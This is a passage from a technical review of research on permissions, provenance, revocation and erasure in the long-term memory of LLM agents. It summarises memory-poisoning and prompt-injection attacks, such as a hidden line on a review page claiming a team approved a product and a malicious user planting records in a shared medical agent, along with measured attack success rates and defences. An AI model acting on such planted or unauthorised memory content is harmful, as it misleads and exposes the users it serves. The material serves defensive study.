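They measured that with 350 pairs of conversations. In one version, the user states something directly, such as that she lives in Seattle. In the other, a third party makes the same claim and she never confirms it. A later task would change her profile, which only her own statement can justify. On average, the memory systems dropped 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims and kept 8.2% with their limits intact. They stored the other 17.8%, most of the claims they kept, as though those claims had more authority than they did.

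The researchers then gave seven models notes with no source. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they evidently couldn't tell the cases apart. Mentioning the source in the note's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%, while adding a separate label stating what the note may authorise lowered it to 5.8%.

When a model chose these labels automatically in a complete system, forbidden actions fell from 59 to 0 out of 350, while successful permitted actions went from 139 to 140. This result comes from one combination of models, which the researchers had selected because it did well on earlier cases. The labels also treat anything the user states as authorised, so an assistant with several users would need to record which user made each statement.

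### False approvals without an attacker

Cerruti and colleagues studied approvals that change over time. One model, the writer, keeps a memory of an organisation's permissions. Another, the executor, decides from that memory alone whether to carry out a request. A hidden ledger records what the organisation allowed. In their example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to 6,000 dollars, then narrows this to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry cannot grant permissions, but the writer adds refreshments to what the buyer may order, and the executor places the order.

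The researchers tested seven writers on invented cases from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When writers saw the whole history at once and stored the permissions as structured records, executors carried out at most 1.5% of unauthorised requests in any field. When writers updated the records session by session, as a long-running agent would, the figures were 26.6% in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.9% in finance.

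The failures came from the false memory rather than the executors. The executors acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials, but carried out only 1 of 390 unauthorised requests after the researchers corrected the memory. AppWorld's agents could have noticed a mismatched username, but a false permission looks exactly like a real one, so even a more careful executor could not tell them apart.

False permissions arose in two ways. Writers sometimes treated a passing mention of a permission as a new grant. In one set of procurement histories, false permissions covered 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody mentioned an outdated permission again, and 17.5% when it came up twice more. At other times, the software rejected a writer's badly formed update and the old memory stayed in place. If that update was a revocation, the agent kept a permission the organisation had withdrawn.

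When the researchers added a log line to the agent's history after each decision, writers created 171 permission records based only on those lines, compared with 4 when the lines were neutral.

Because the causes differ, a remedy for one can worsen the other. An instruction to record only permissions from an authorised approver lowered unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance but raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where it led to more rejected updates. Deleting every permission with a doubtful source lowered unauthorised actions overall from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests that executors carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%.

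Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three sessions worked best, with an average of 4.3% and no loss of legitimate work. But timing mattered a great deal. In one procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading mention and 48.1% when two more updates followed it. Rebuilding also requires a company to keep the full history, including every secret in it.

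### Tying authority to its origin

Several designs prevent a stored item from gaining authority as models rewrite it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes one called TMA-NM to defend against deliberate attacks. It labels each item by the channel through which it arrived, regardless of its wording. Something the user typed can justify an action such as a payment, but text from a web page or another user's message can't. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text inherits the lowest trust among its sources, so a summary of a web page has no more authority than the page.

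Under TMA-NM, an agent can still use an untrusted value if at least two independent trusted sources support it, such as a company register and a bank, or if the user approves the action. Each approval is valid once, for a specific tool, value and amount. In Louck's own tests on eight models, attacks that disguised an item's origin succeeded in 47% to 68% of attempts against other kinds of defence and never against TMA-NM.

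Louck also wrote a formal model of the design and had a program check all 3,270 of its reachable states. None allowed an untrusted item to cause an important action without the required support. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and a partly manual argument extends the result to larger systems. These results depend on correct origin labels, so a compromised tool that the system trusts would undermine them. The design restricts only actions, so an untrusted note can still distort an answer.

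Refusing untrusted items outright can make a memory useless. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, instead decide separately for each use. Their system gives every stored claim three labels:

- Kind is what the claim would do if the agent adopted it. The kinds run from a description, which binds nobody, through an attribute of someone, a preference and a rule to a permission.
- Authority is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish. A user's own words can establish a permission, but a web page can establish only a description.
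- Scope is the person for whom that authority counts.

The claim then works at the lower of the first two levels:

effective level = min(kind, authority)

Before searching, a model decides what kind of claim the request needs and whom it concerns. The system retrieves a claim only if its level is high enough. If the claim is above the level of a description, its scope must also cover that person. In Li and colleagues' example, a review page contains a hidden line claiming that Alice's team has approved a password manager called LockNest. The assistant can report the line if Alice asks what the review said, but the system withholds it if she asks which product to roll out, because a web page can't establish her team's preference.

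On MPBench, a test with thousands of planted memories, SAFE-Mem lowered the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent still recalled 86.3% of what users had asked it to remember. Li and colleagues also tested TMA-NM, which matched SAFE-Mem against attacks with that model but recalled only 9.6%. They counted answers and used a strict version of TMA-NM that withheld everything derived from outside text. Louck, who counted properly supported actions instead, reports that TMA-NM lost no legitimate ones. A looser version than the one Li and colleagues used kept more but let through 39.4% of attacks with GPT-4o-mini.

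The scope label matters most for a shared assistant. In a test on a medical agent whose users share one memory, a malicious user planted records that redirected other users' questions to the wrong patient. The agent, running GPT-4o-mini, still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem checked each call and let none of that code run. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving every user a separate memory also stopped the attacks, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

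Li and colleagues prove that text from outside sources can never count as more than a description unless a user endorses it, however an attacker words or repeats it. The proof assumes that the software correctly records how each sentence arrived. It doesn't cover the model that classifies what each request needs, which helps explain why attacks sometimes succeed. When GPT-4o-mini was used for this step, it classified 44.1% of the requests in credential-theft attacks as needing only a description, which any source can supply.

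SAFE-Mem also leaves descriptions open to every user. In the office, it should stop the assistant from applying the director's rule about drafts to the contractor's letters, and its check on tool calls should block a payroll login that relies on her note. But if the contractor asked what the director had said about the engineer's pay, the rules would allow the assistant to tell him, because they control authority and don't keep memories confidential.

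### How long an approval lasts

All these designs let a user approve something, and that approval can outlast its purpose. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) hide untrusted memory from the main model until someone confirms the exact value at a gate. They proved, and checked with the proof software Lean 4, that a remembered outside value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user has approved that value for that tool. The proof assumes that every approval is sound.

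An approval in PerMIT is reusable and isn't tied to a task, a purpose or a date. If the director confirms a supplier's bank account for one invoice in March, the gate won't require another confirmation when the assistant pays a different invoice to that account in June. In the version for shared memory, enough approvals from different people let later users skip the confirmation too. Louck's single-use approvals avoid this build-up, but the director would have to confirm the account every time the assistant relied on its memory of it. People who see the same question every day may stop reading it.

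## How can shared memory follow permissions that change?

The simplest way to keep the director's notes from the contractor is to give every user a separate memory, so nobody has to decide which notes are sensitive. When the contractor makes a request, the assistant searches only what it learned while working for him, so Monday's salary note can't enter his context, even if it is relevant.

Separate memories also block sharing that everyone would want. If the manager tells the assistant that the project deadline has moved to May, the contractor's estimate will use the old date until someone tells the assistant again in his session. In Li and colleagues' medical test, separation blocked most of the notes that harmless questions would otherwise have retrieved.

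Giving each user a separate memory doesn't separate one person's roles either. The HR director who is also organising the office move has a single memory, so a search for the removal contractors' update also covers her pay notes. It also doesn't follow changes in access, since the manager's memory still contains her notes from the HR folder after IT removes her access to that folder.

### Checking what a note was made from

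In *Collaborative Memory*, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a memory shared among several users, with every note checked against current permissions. Their design, developed at Accenture, assumes a group of specialised agents. Administrators maintain links between users and the agents they may use, and between agents and the resources they may read, such as databases or document collections. They can change these links at any time. At time *t*, A(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents user *u* may use, and R(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources agent *a* may read.

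After an agent finishes part of a task, a model turns the exchange into short notes. The software attaches a permanent record to each note *m*: when the agents made it, for which user, which agents contributed, A(*m*), and which resources they read, R(*m*). When agent *a* later works for user *u*, it can use the note only if

A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*)

The user must currently be allowed to use every agent that helped make the note, and the agent serving the user must currently be allowed to read every resource used to make it.

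Suppose each document counts as a resource. On Monday, a budget agent reads the pay list and the project plan for the director and saves the note "Staff costs for the migration project: 54,000 euros". The manager may use the budget agent too.

| Day | Agents the manager may use | Documents the budget agent may read | Can she get the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | budget, planning | pay list, project plan | Yes |
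| Tuesday | budget, planning | project plan | No, because the pay list is missing |
| Wednesday | planning | pay list, project plan | No, because the budget agent is missing |

Nobody edits or deletes the note on any of these days. On Tuesday, a note made from the project plan alone would still be available. If the administrator restored the pay list without changing anything else, the staff costs would be available again. Tuesday's change affects everyone who uses the budget agent, while Wednesday's affects only the manager.

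The memory has two tiers: private notes for the user whose request produced them, and shared notes for anyone who passes the check. A write policy decides what goes into each tier, and a read policy can limit or rewrite what the software retrieves. In the experiments, a model wrote the notes for both tiers. For the shared tier, it was instructed to keep generally useful knowledge and remove details about particular users. The read policy passed on permitted notes unchanged.

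### What the check assumes

The check on resources protects only information that came from a resource. When the director typed the salary into the conversation, the assistant read no document, so R(*m*) is empty. An empty set is a subset of every set, so anyone who may use that assistant would pass the check. The salary is safe only if the software keeps it in the private tier, or if the model removes it before writing to the shared tier. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that models can occasionally breach such policies.

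The condition also checks only the agent's access to resources, not the user's. If a company runs one assistant on one service account, the assistant can read the HR folder no matter who is asking, so notes made from that folder pass the check even when the contractor asks. To benefit from the design, the company would have to split the assistant into agents with different access and keep the contractor from using the HR agent.

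An access restriction can also be lost when an agent answers from an old note without reopening the original document, and the software saves a new note about the answer. Rezazadeh and colleagues define R(*m*) as the resources accessed while the agents were making the note, which leaves open whether reading an old note counts as accessing its sources. If it doesn't, the new note has no resources listed, so the original document's restrictions don't carry over to it.

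*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that handles this case. A new record inherits the identifiers of every note and source the agent used to write it, and only agents with permission for all of them may read it. But if none of the sources has any permissions recorded, every agent working on the task may read the new record, even if the permissions were left out by mistake.

### What the experiments measured

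Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three tests, using GPT-4o throughout the system. In the first, five users asked questions from a set of 2,556 about 609 news articles, which were divided by subject among six agents. When half the questions were common to all users, sharing memory cut lookups in the articles by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy, as judged by a model, averaged above 90%. Every user could use every agent, so this test measured the savings from sharing memory but not whether the system could enforce restrictions.

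The second test did restrict access. Four users with different business roles worked through 200 invented queries, and only the strategy director could use all four agents. Sharing memory reduced lookups again, but the queries had no reference answers, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy.

Only the third test changed permissions while it ran. Five users each had 20 science questions, four on each of five subjects, and each subject had its own agent and collection of papers. The researchers repeated the same 100 questions at nine stages, increasing the number of links between users and agents from 5 to all 25, then removing links until 5 remained. Average accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.61, then fell to 0.37. Lookups per question fell from 0.46 at the first stage to 0.06 at the last, because the agents could reuse their notes.

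The usage records show that questions reached only the agents and collections that each user had links to, but they don't show that withdrawn material stayed out of the answers. At the start and end of the test, users had 5 of the 25 links, which gave them access to the right collection for only 20 of the 100 questions. Yet accuracy was above 20% both times, and ten points higher at the end. This could have innocent explanations, such as the model's general knowledge, partial credit or notes that users were still allowed to read, but notes with incomplete records of their sources could have the same effect. A better test would plant an invented fact in one collection, withdraw access to that collection, and search later answers for the fact.

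There were also few users, and they were simulated. Rezazadeh and colleagues say they haven't explored large companies, where many people work at once and roles change quickly.

### Teams and trust levels

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a memory service for larger groups of agents. Each record has a scope, which may be one agent, a team, the whole customer account or a specially restricted group. Each agent has a trust level from 0 to 3, and it needs level 2 to read another team's records. Scopes and trust levels are easier to manage than a list of sources for every note. However, the rule doesn't tie a record's scope to its source documents, so if the company restricts the pay list, a team record that quotes it stays readable.

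After the developers fixed the flaw in looking up records by number, they tested the lookup again. Agents at level 1 obtained none of 36 records from other teams, and agents at level 2 obtained all 36. The service replied "not found" to the level 1 agents, so they didn't learn that the records existed.

Search was less reliable. In 72 of 164 cases it returned a record from outside the team specified in the request, and it missed 4 of the 28 records it should have found. In a separate test, none of 80 searches by agents on other teams found a record that wasn't meant for them, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. All these figures come from the developers' own tests on a single customer account.

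The service also has to replace outdated facts. When it accepted two contradictory records, the newer one correctly replaced the older in all 90 cases. But a duplicate filter runs first, and it rejected 206 of 400 writes in that test. Some of these were repetitive test sentences, but a correction often differs from the original by one word, which makes it look like a duplicate. If a company recorded that a contractor no longer has access, the filter could discard the update.

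### Letting a model label the notes

Somebody has to decide the scope of each note, and users are unlikely to do it by hand. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, a system from Microsoft, have a model label each note as public or private. A user *u* can then retrieve a note *m* only if

*m* is public, or *m* is private and *u* owns it

The search index applies this rule before it ranks anything, so a single index protects private notes as well as separate memories would, and everyone can still use the public ones. The software compares a new private note only with the same user's other private notes, so the director's half of a fact never merges with the manager's if both are labelled private.

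To test the system, the researchers built a benchmark of 672 invented exchanges with 93 users, covering coding, customer support, education and travel. The five models labeled between 89.5% and 96.0% of notes correctly, with GPT-5.4 the most accurate. The index enforces wrong labels as strictly as right ones, so even with GPT-5.4, about 4 notes in 100 would go to the wrong audience. The accuracy figures don't distinguish private notes that everyone can read from public notes that colleagues can't find, and the first mistake is usually much worse.

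The models were less consistent at deciding whether a message called for saving, retrieving, changing or deleting a note. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, made exactly the expected choice for 58.8% of messages, or 70.5% after allowing for its earlier mistakes. A model acting as a more lenient judge accepted 89.5%. Missing a request to delete something matters more than some other mistakes, because the information stays in the memory.

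Two labels are also too few for most offices. The engineer's salary may be suitable to share with the director and the manager but not the contractor, and AIM can't express that. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future work limit public notes to groups of users. For now, anybody can also add a false public note, which the assistant may then use for everyone.

### Storing less in the first place

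A company has less to revoke if the agent saves fewer facts. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a system at Apple for producing dashboards and reports. The system keeps the user's standing instructions, a description of the data, the tool settings and the rules for the output. It discards the conversation, the model's reasoning and the record of tool calls.

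Colleagues can load the saved workspace and connect their own data. Owners control it, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it but can't change the original. Such a system would let the HR director share the format of her pay letters without sharing Monday's conversation.

In one test on four public datasets, the researchers gave the agent, running on Claude Opus 4, a formatting instruction and later asked it to redo the dashboard with new data, without repeating the instruction. The agent succeeded in all 12 trials with selective memory, 8 of 12 with the full transcript, and none without memory. The difference between 12 and 8 isn't statistically significant, but using the transcript took twice as much input. The agent with selective memory also started from its earlier dashboard, so the saved instructions may not be the only reason it succeeded.

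On 24 tasks based on real company requests, the agent completed 23 with selective memory, 17 with the transcript and 19 without memory. None of these differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Neither test measured leaks. Discarding conversations can still leave private facts behind, because the description of the data includes sample rows and lists of the values in some columns. A workspace built on payroll data could save real salaries and pass them to every colleague who loads it. For sensitive sources, the company would have to leave the samples out or check each viewer's access to them.

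### When the software ignores a revocation

All these designs depend on a change taking effect the next time somebody searches the memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether this happens in five memory systems when an organisation replaces a rule. In one of their nine scenarios, the old rule lets a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new rule forbids it. The researchers stored both rules and asked an agent whether to approve a release.

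Several systems mark an old rule as invalid but keep it, which is useful for audits. Graphiti returned such rules by default. Mem0 withheld them by default but returned them when the researchers changed one setting. In the two configurations that returned old rules, the old rule appeared in every scenario and ranked above its replacement, and the nine models tested acted on it in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The models could not tell which rule was current because they received the text of the rules without the marks.

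Telling the models to ignore outdated rules lowered the rate only to 37.2%, but the rate fell to zero when the software removed marked rules before the models read anything.

That filter works only if old rules carry a mark it can read. Zep, another of the systems, marks old rules but doesn't show the marks to the application. Mem0, langmem and cognee didn't record that one rule had replaced another in any of the nine scenarios where they had to infer it from ordinary text. Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictions instead, but on Zep it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810. An early version of the guard assumed that search order showed which rule was newer. With one system, it hid the current rule and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

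These tests covered outdated rules, not users who had lost access, but a label such as "HR only" would fail in the same way if the software stored it with a note and never filtered by it. Checking that a note is genuine is also not enough. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after someone cancels the booking. Its design separately checks whether the user may see an item, whether it is still valid, whether it suits the current task and where it came from.

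Revocation also has to reach the notes that agents made from a source. When someone revokes a source in *MAP-Graph*, the software immediately updates the records that refer to it directly. It traces the ancestry of more distant descendants, such as a summary of a summary, when an agent retrieves them. A cached copy that bypasses this trace would remain usable after the revocation.

### Refusing, hiding and erasing

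Even when the assistant refuses to repeat the salary, the figure is still in its context, and a differently worded question may reveal it. The refusal would nevertheless count as a success in Ren and colleagues' forgetting rate.

Hiding a note from a search keeps it out of the agent's context but leaves it in storage. This is appropriate when the manager changes teams, because the director still needs the note. If the engineer has a right to have her data erased, the company has to destroy the note for everyone.

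Much of what developers call forgetting leaves the information in place. According to *Always-On Agents*, the most common method gradually lowers the ranking of old notes, so the right question can still bring one back. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, warns that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the system has removed the conversation that supported it. Saved outputs and learned skills can also outlive their source, according to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026). *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes the message and everything the model derived from it. Its proposed system finds those items by recording which messages depend on which, with some loss of usefulness.

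In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how much information remains after an ordinary deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write the memory. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and simulated an attacker who had stolen every file and every current encryption key.

With ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Deleted text can survive in unused parts of a database, the search index and backups, and Mem0 also copies the text of a deleted note into a history table. The researchers then encrypted each item with its own key and destroyed the key on deletion. This dealt with the text left in storage, but the attacker could still recover 67 secrets because the model had copied them into other notes, which had their own keys.

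The researchers' system, LinEra, calculates the key for each note from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. To erase a message, the software permanently gives up its ability to calculate that message's key. It then can't calculate the key of any summary, extracted fact or index entry that depends on the message, so all of them become unreadable at once, including the copies in backups. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

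The drawback is that LinEra also erases notes that never contained the secret. If users delete a random share *p* of messages, and the model saw *f* messages while writing a note, the chance of losing that note is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on 4 messages has a 3.9% chance of being lost, but a note based on 100 has a 63% chance. This is why LinEra erased far more notes when the model had summarised whole sessions than when it had processed four messages at a time. The software can rewrite lost notes from the remaining messages, using another call to the model for each affected session. In the whole-session version, deleting 1% of messages lowered the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the notes brought it back to 27.9.

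If the director also mentioned the salary in a second message, LinEra can't erase it from there unless she deletes that message too. It also can't erase copies that left the system before the deletion. If the HR agent had already sent the figure to an estimates agent with its own memory, the estimates agent would still have it.

*TRACE* deals with part of this problem for agents that share a memory. Each agent keeps its own past experiences but can retrieve only those linked to items that have passed the shared checks, so a rejected fact can't return through an agent's private notes. This hides the copy but doesn't erase it. If another company's agents hold copies, a company may only be able to ask for their deletion, as Asana did after its bug.

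## How can a memory be limited to the people who were present when it was recorded?

The shared memory systems described so far check whether one person may see a note. That is enough when only that person reads the reply, but in a group chat everyone can read it.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes a finance chief who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel using her permissions. She is allowed to read salary data, but not everyone in the channel is. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) adds a junior analyst who asks about the compensation budget. The agent opens the executive salary schedules and reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

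Checking the analyst's permissions would have prevented this leak. But if the finance chief had asked the question herself, she would have passed any check on the requester, and the analyst would still have read the answer.

Kolhe's remedy is to work out what every member of the channel may read before the agent retrieves anything, and to give the agent access to nothing else. If P(*u*) is the set of documents that person *u* may read, and V is the set of people who will see the reply, the agent may use only

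⋂ P(*u*), taken over every *u* in V

This set consists of the documents that every viewer is allowed to read, and it can be small. If each of ten people is allowed to read a random 90% of a company's files, only about 35% of the files are open to all ten (0.9¹⁰). Colleagues tend to lack access to the same files, so the usual loss is probably smaller, but one outside guest could reduce the set to almost nothing.

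Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells access-control software, and supports the argument with four serious security flaws from 2025. These flaws are poor evidence for this remedy, because checking the permissions of a channel's members would probably have stopped none of them. In three of them an attacker got an agent to send data to an outside address, and in the fourth an attacker could impersonate a user.

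Answering a question may also require both documents that everyone in the channel may read and documents that only some members may read. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists three options: the agent can refuse, answer the permitted part and explain the omission, or ask for a narrower question. The second is the most helpful, but explaining the omission reveals to the channel that the restricted documents exist.

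### Can the model keep track of the audience itself?

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can decide what to tell a group. It uses 562 generated workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team. The assistant's memory contains a private fact about that person, such as a health condition, mixed with useful details such as the hours they can work. A colleague then asks a question, and a careless answer would reveal the private fact as an explanation.

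In one comparison, the researchers told the model who should not learn the fact. GPT-5.5 revealed it in 14.2% of cases when only one colleague would see the reply, and in 26.7% when the whole group would see it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 9.9% and 23.5%. Six of the seven models revealed the fact more often in groups.

Without any such note, GPT-5.5 leaked the fact in 49.0% of group conversations. The strictest privacy instruction lowered this to 9.3%, but the share of replies that used any helpful detail from memory also fell, from 82.0% to 65.8%. The researchers then asked the models simpler questions about the same conversations, such as who was taking part and who already knew the fact. The two strongest models often answered all of these correctly for conversations in which they had leaked the fact. They could apparently identify who should not learn it but still disclosed it,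 so a clearer description of the audience may not be enough to prevent leaks.

The conversations are synthetic, and language models graded the replies. The test also covers only workplace teams, where it may be easier to tell who should know what than in a group of friends.

Long-term memory extends the problem beyond the current conversation. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, an agent that one of the researchers built and used in a group chat. Liv could save something from his private messages in a memory file, and a later group session could load that file. Information from the group can also reach private chats or groups with different members.

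### The admission rule

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that applies before the model reads anything. Every item in memory carries an audience, the set of people who were present when the software recorded it. For each turn of a conversation, the software identifies the viewers, including any other agents in the chat. If V(*C*) is the set of viewers for turn *C*, and A is an item's audience, the item may enter the context only if

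V(*C*) ⊆ A

A memory's audience is the people who took part in the conversation where it was recorded. The agent may use the memory only if every current viewer belongs to that audience. The check on documents works the same way, except that an administrator sets the list of readers.

Liu designed the rule for a personal agent that acts for one owner. The owner belongs to every audience and counts as a viewer of every turn. In Liu's example, the agent knows one fact from a group with Alice and Bob, one from a conversation with Alice alone, and one that is public. The three facts might be a delivery date, Alice's plan to look for another job, and the office's opening hours.

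| Current turn | Delivery date (owner, Alice, Bob) | Alice's job plans (owner, Alice) | Opening hours (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's private chat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group with Alice and Bob | Yes | No | Yes |
| A viewer the software can't identify | No | No | Yes |
| Owner alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bob heard the delivery date in the group, so the agent can also use it when he writes privately. The agent can't use Alice's job plans in the group, even though she is there, because Bob is there too and wasn't present when they were recorded. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes anyone might be and allows only public items.

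A memory that tags items only by user can't make these distinctions, because a tag with Alice's name doesn't show whether she said something privately or in front of Bob. The audience rule also lets the agent use at least as much when there are fewer viewers, since anything suitable for the whole group is suitable for each member.

The rule can also block information that everyone present already knows. If Alice and Bob each learn the new deadline in a private chat, the agent holds one item for the owner and Alice and another for the owner and Bob. The agent can't mention the deadline in a group with both Alice and Bob, because neither item's audience includes them both. Liu accepts this limitation because combining the audiences would require software to infer from the content that the items hold the same fact.

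New members cause a larger problem. Suppose Alice, Bob and the owner have used a channel for a year, and then Carol joins. She wasn't present for any of the earlier conversations, so the agent can no longer use what it learned from them when it answers in the channel. This happens even if the chat software lets Carol scroll back and read every message.

The rule also fits an office assistant less well than a personal one. If the HR director owned the assistant, the salary note from her private session would stay out of the contractor's context. But she would also be in the audience for everything the manager told it. To keep the manager's notes from her, the company would have to make a technical account the owner, and whoever controlled that account could recall everything.

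### Labels and summaries

Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, which followed a month later, extends the rule to the rest of an item's life. The software determines the audience from the email addresses, account names or phone numbers that the messaging service provides for the conversation. A separate component matches these to people. If the software can't identify who was present, it doesn't save the item.

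A language model never sets or edits the label. Writing "everyone may read this" in a message can't widen an item's audience, because the software doesn't use the message's wording to set the label. In Johnson and colleagues' system, a model classifies each note as public or private, so such a sentence might well affect the result.

Items made from other items, such as summaries, also need an audience. Liu allows four treatments:

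- **Partition.** The software keeps a separate item for each audience. Instead of merging the manager's remark about the migration project with the director's remark about the salary, it writes two notes.
- **Intersection.** If the result can't be divided, as with a total, only people in the audience of every source may see it. An item made from the delivery date and Alice's job plans would be open to the owner and Alice.
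- **Grant.** The owner explicitly approves one further audience for one particular item.
- **Suppression.** If the record of sources is incomplete, the software doesn't create the item, or it quarantines it.

Intersection is safe, but it can leave almost nobody with access. Only the owner can open an item made from one private chat with Alice and another with Bob, even if it contains nothing sensitive from either chat. Intersection still preserves more than suppression does. In eight small test cases, a direct lookup could find the derived item every time with intersection and never with suppression, though search ranked it first in only four of the eight.

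With suppression, the owner loses a summary if the record of its sources is missing, but nothing is exposed. By contrast, a new record in *MAP-Graph* is open to every agent on the task if its permissions are missing.

### Grants that stay separate

Suppose the owner lets the agent discuss Alice's job plans with Bob, and later also with Carol. These are two separate grants, one covering the owner and Bob, the other covering the owner and Carol. The agent may use the fact in a private chat with either of them, but not in a group with both. If the software merged the grants, it would allow a group conversation the owner never approved.

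New items don't inherit grants either. The software works out a summary's audience from the original audiences of its sources. Otherwise, Bob could still read a summary written under his grant after the owner withdrew the grant. If a source is available in a conversation only because of a grant, the software doesn't save anything derived from that source in that conversation.

The full rule at time *t* is therefore

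Adm(*C*, *t*) = {*m* : Current(*m*, *t*) and V(*C*) ⊆ A for some A in AuthSets(*m*, *t*)}

AuthSets(*m*, *t*) contains the item's original audience and each grant in force, as separate sets. Current(*m*, *t*) is true only if the item has a complete record of its sources and neither the item nor any of those sources has been replaced, revoked or quarantined.

The software checks the rule before every call to the model, using a copy of the permissions and the list of viewers that stays fixed for that call. If the call fails, the software has to check again before retrying, because someone might have joined the channel in the meantime. A change made while the model is working takes effect at the next call.

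Revoking a grant means deleting one record. If Bob leaves the company, the software removes him from every audience without deleting any items. Liu describes these changes but doesn't evaluate whether they work.

### Filtering before or after ranking

Search software can apply such a rule either by ranking all the items by relevance and then removing those the viewers may not see, or by removing those items first and ranking the rest. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide from a maker of permission-checking software, calls filtering after ranking the most common approach and recommends it when a search returns a manageable number of candidates.

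*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as the easiest approach to build and the weakest. The database has already returned the forbidden text, so a single faulty filter can expose it to the model. Filtering before retrieval uses labels stored with each piece of text, and a policy change may mean rewriting many of them. The paper's example, an insurance system, filters before retrieval, checks again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted material in a separate store.

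Without a filter, ranking search results gives almost no protection. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that an unfiltered system shared by several organisations returned another organisation's data in 98% to 100% of test searches.

The order of searching and filtering also affects how much permitted information the agent finds. Suppose the software fetches the 20 most relevant notes for Bob's question, and 18 of them are about private conversations with other people. Filtering afterwards leaves two notes, even if 50 notes that Bob is allowed to see ranked just below the top 20. Filtering beforehand fills all 20 places with permitted notes. The software could also filter afterwards and then fetch more notes, but the number needed isn't known in advance.

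The earlier check also matters before the agent has chosen a record. If someone asks about "Maria's contract" and the assistant lists three Marias, the list itself may reveal that one of them is a client. *Beyond Document Retrieval* therefore applies the access rules before the user sees any possible matches.

Even when Liu's test system filters notes first, hidden notes could slightly influence the order of the permitted ones. The search engine gives more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection, which includes notes the viewers can't see. Removing this influence would require separate word statistics for each audience.

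Both kinds of search filter keep a note out of the model's context, whereas a filter on the model's reply has to recognise every way of rewording the note. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers protect document-search systems, includes an experiment with a guard against word-for-word copying. The guard eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running a small open model.

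### What the guarantee depends on

If every path into the context goes through the check, any item in the context has passed it. One of the item's authorised audiences therefore contained all the current viewers, so everyone who sees the reply belongs to that audience. If the item is a summary whose audience is the intersection of its sources' audiences, each viewer also belongs to the original audience of every source. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, because the model can't repeat an item it never received.

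The check also never rejects a current item that the viewers are allowed to see, because it tries each authorised audience in turn. A search may still rank such an item too low for it to be used.

The proof mostly restates the rule, so its value depends on the three assumptions behind it. The first is that the software correctly identifies the people present. A shared or forged account defeats this rule, just as it defeats a filter by user. Identifying people by speech is harder, because a microphone doesn't supply a list of who is in the room. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such assistants, lists verifying who said what as an open problem.

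Liu tested four ways of handling missing, conflicting or otherwise faulty evidence of identity:

| Response to faulty evidence | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Use only public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Restrict new items to the owner until someone resolves the identity | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |
| Delay labelling and quarantine the items | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |

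These counts come from constructed cases, so they don't predict how often faults would occur. They show that refusing to guess stops the leaks but can make between a quarter and two thirds of the permitted information unavailable while the fault lasts.

The second assumption is that the software has a complete record of where each item came from. It builds this record from the items it gave the model, rather than asking the model to list its sources. If a developer adds a summarising step that doesn't record its sources, nobody can work out who should be allowed to see the summary.

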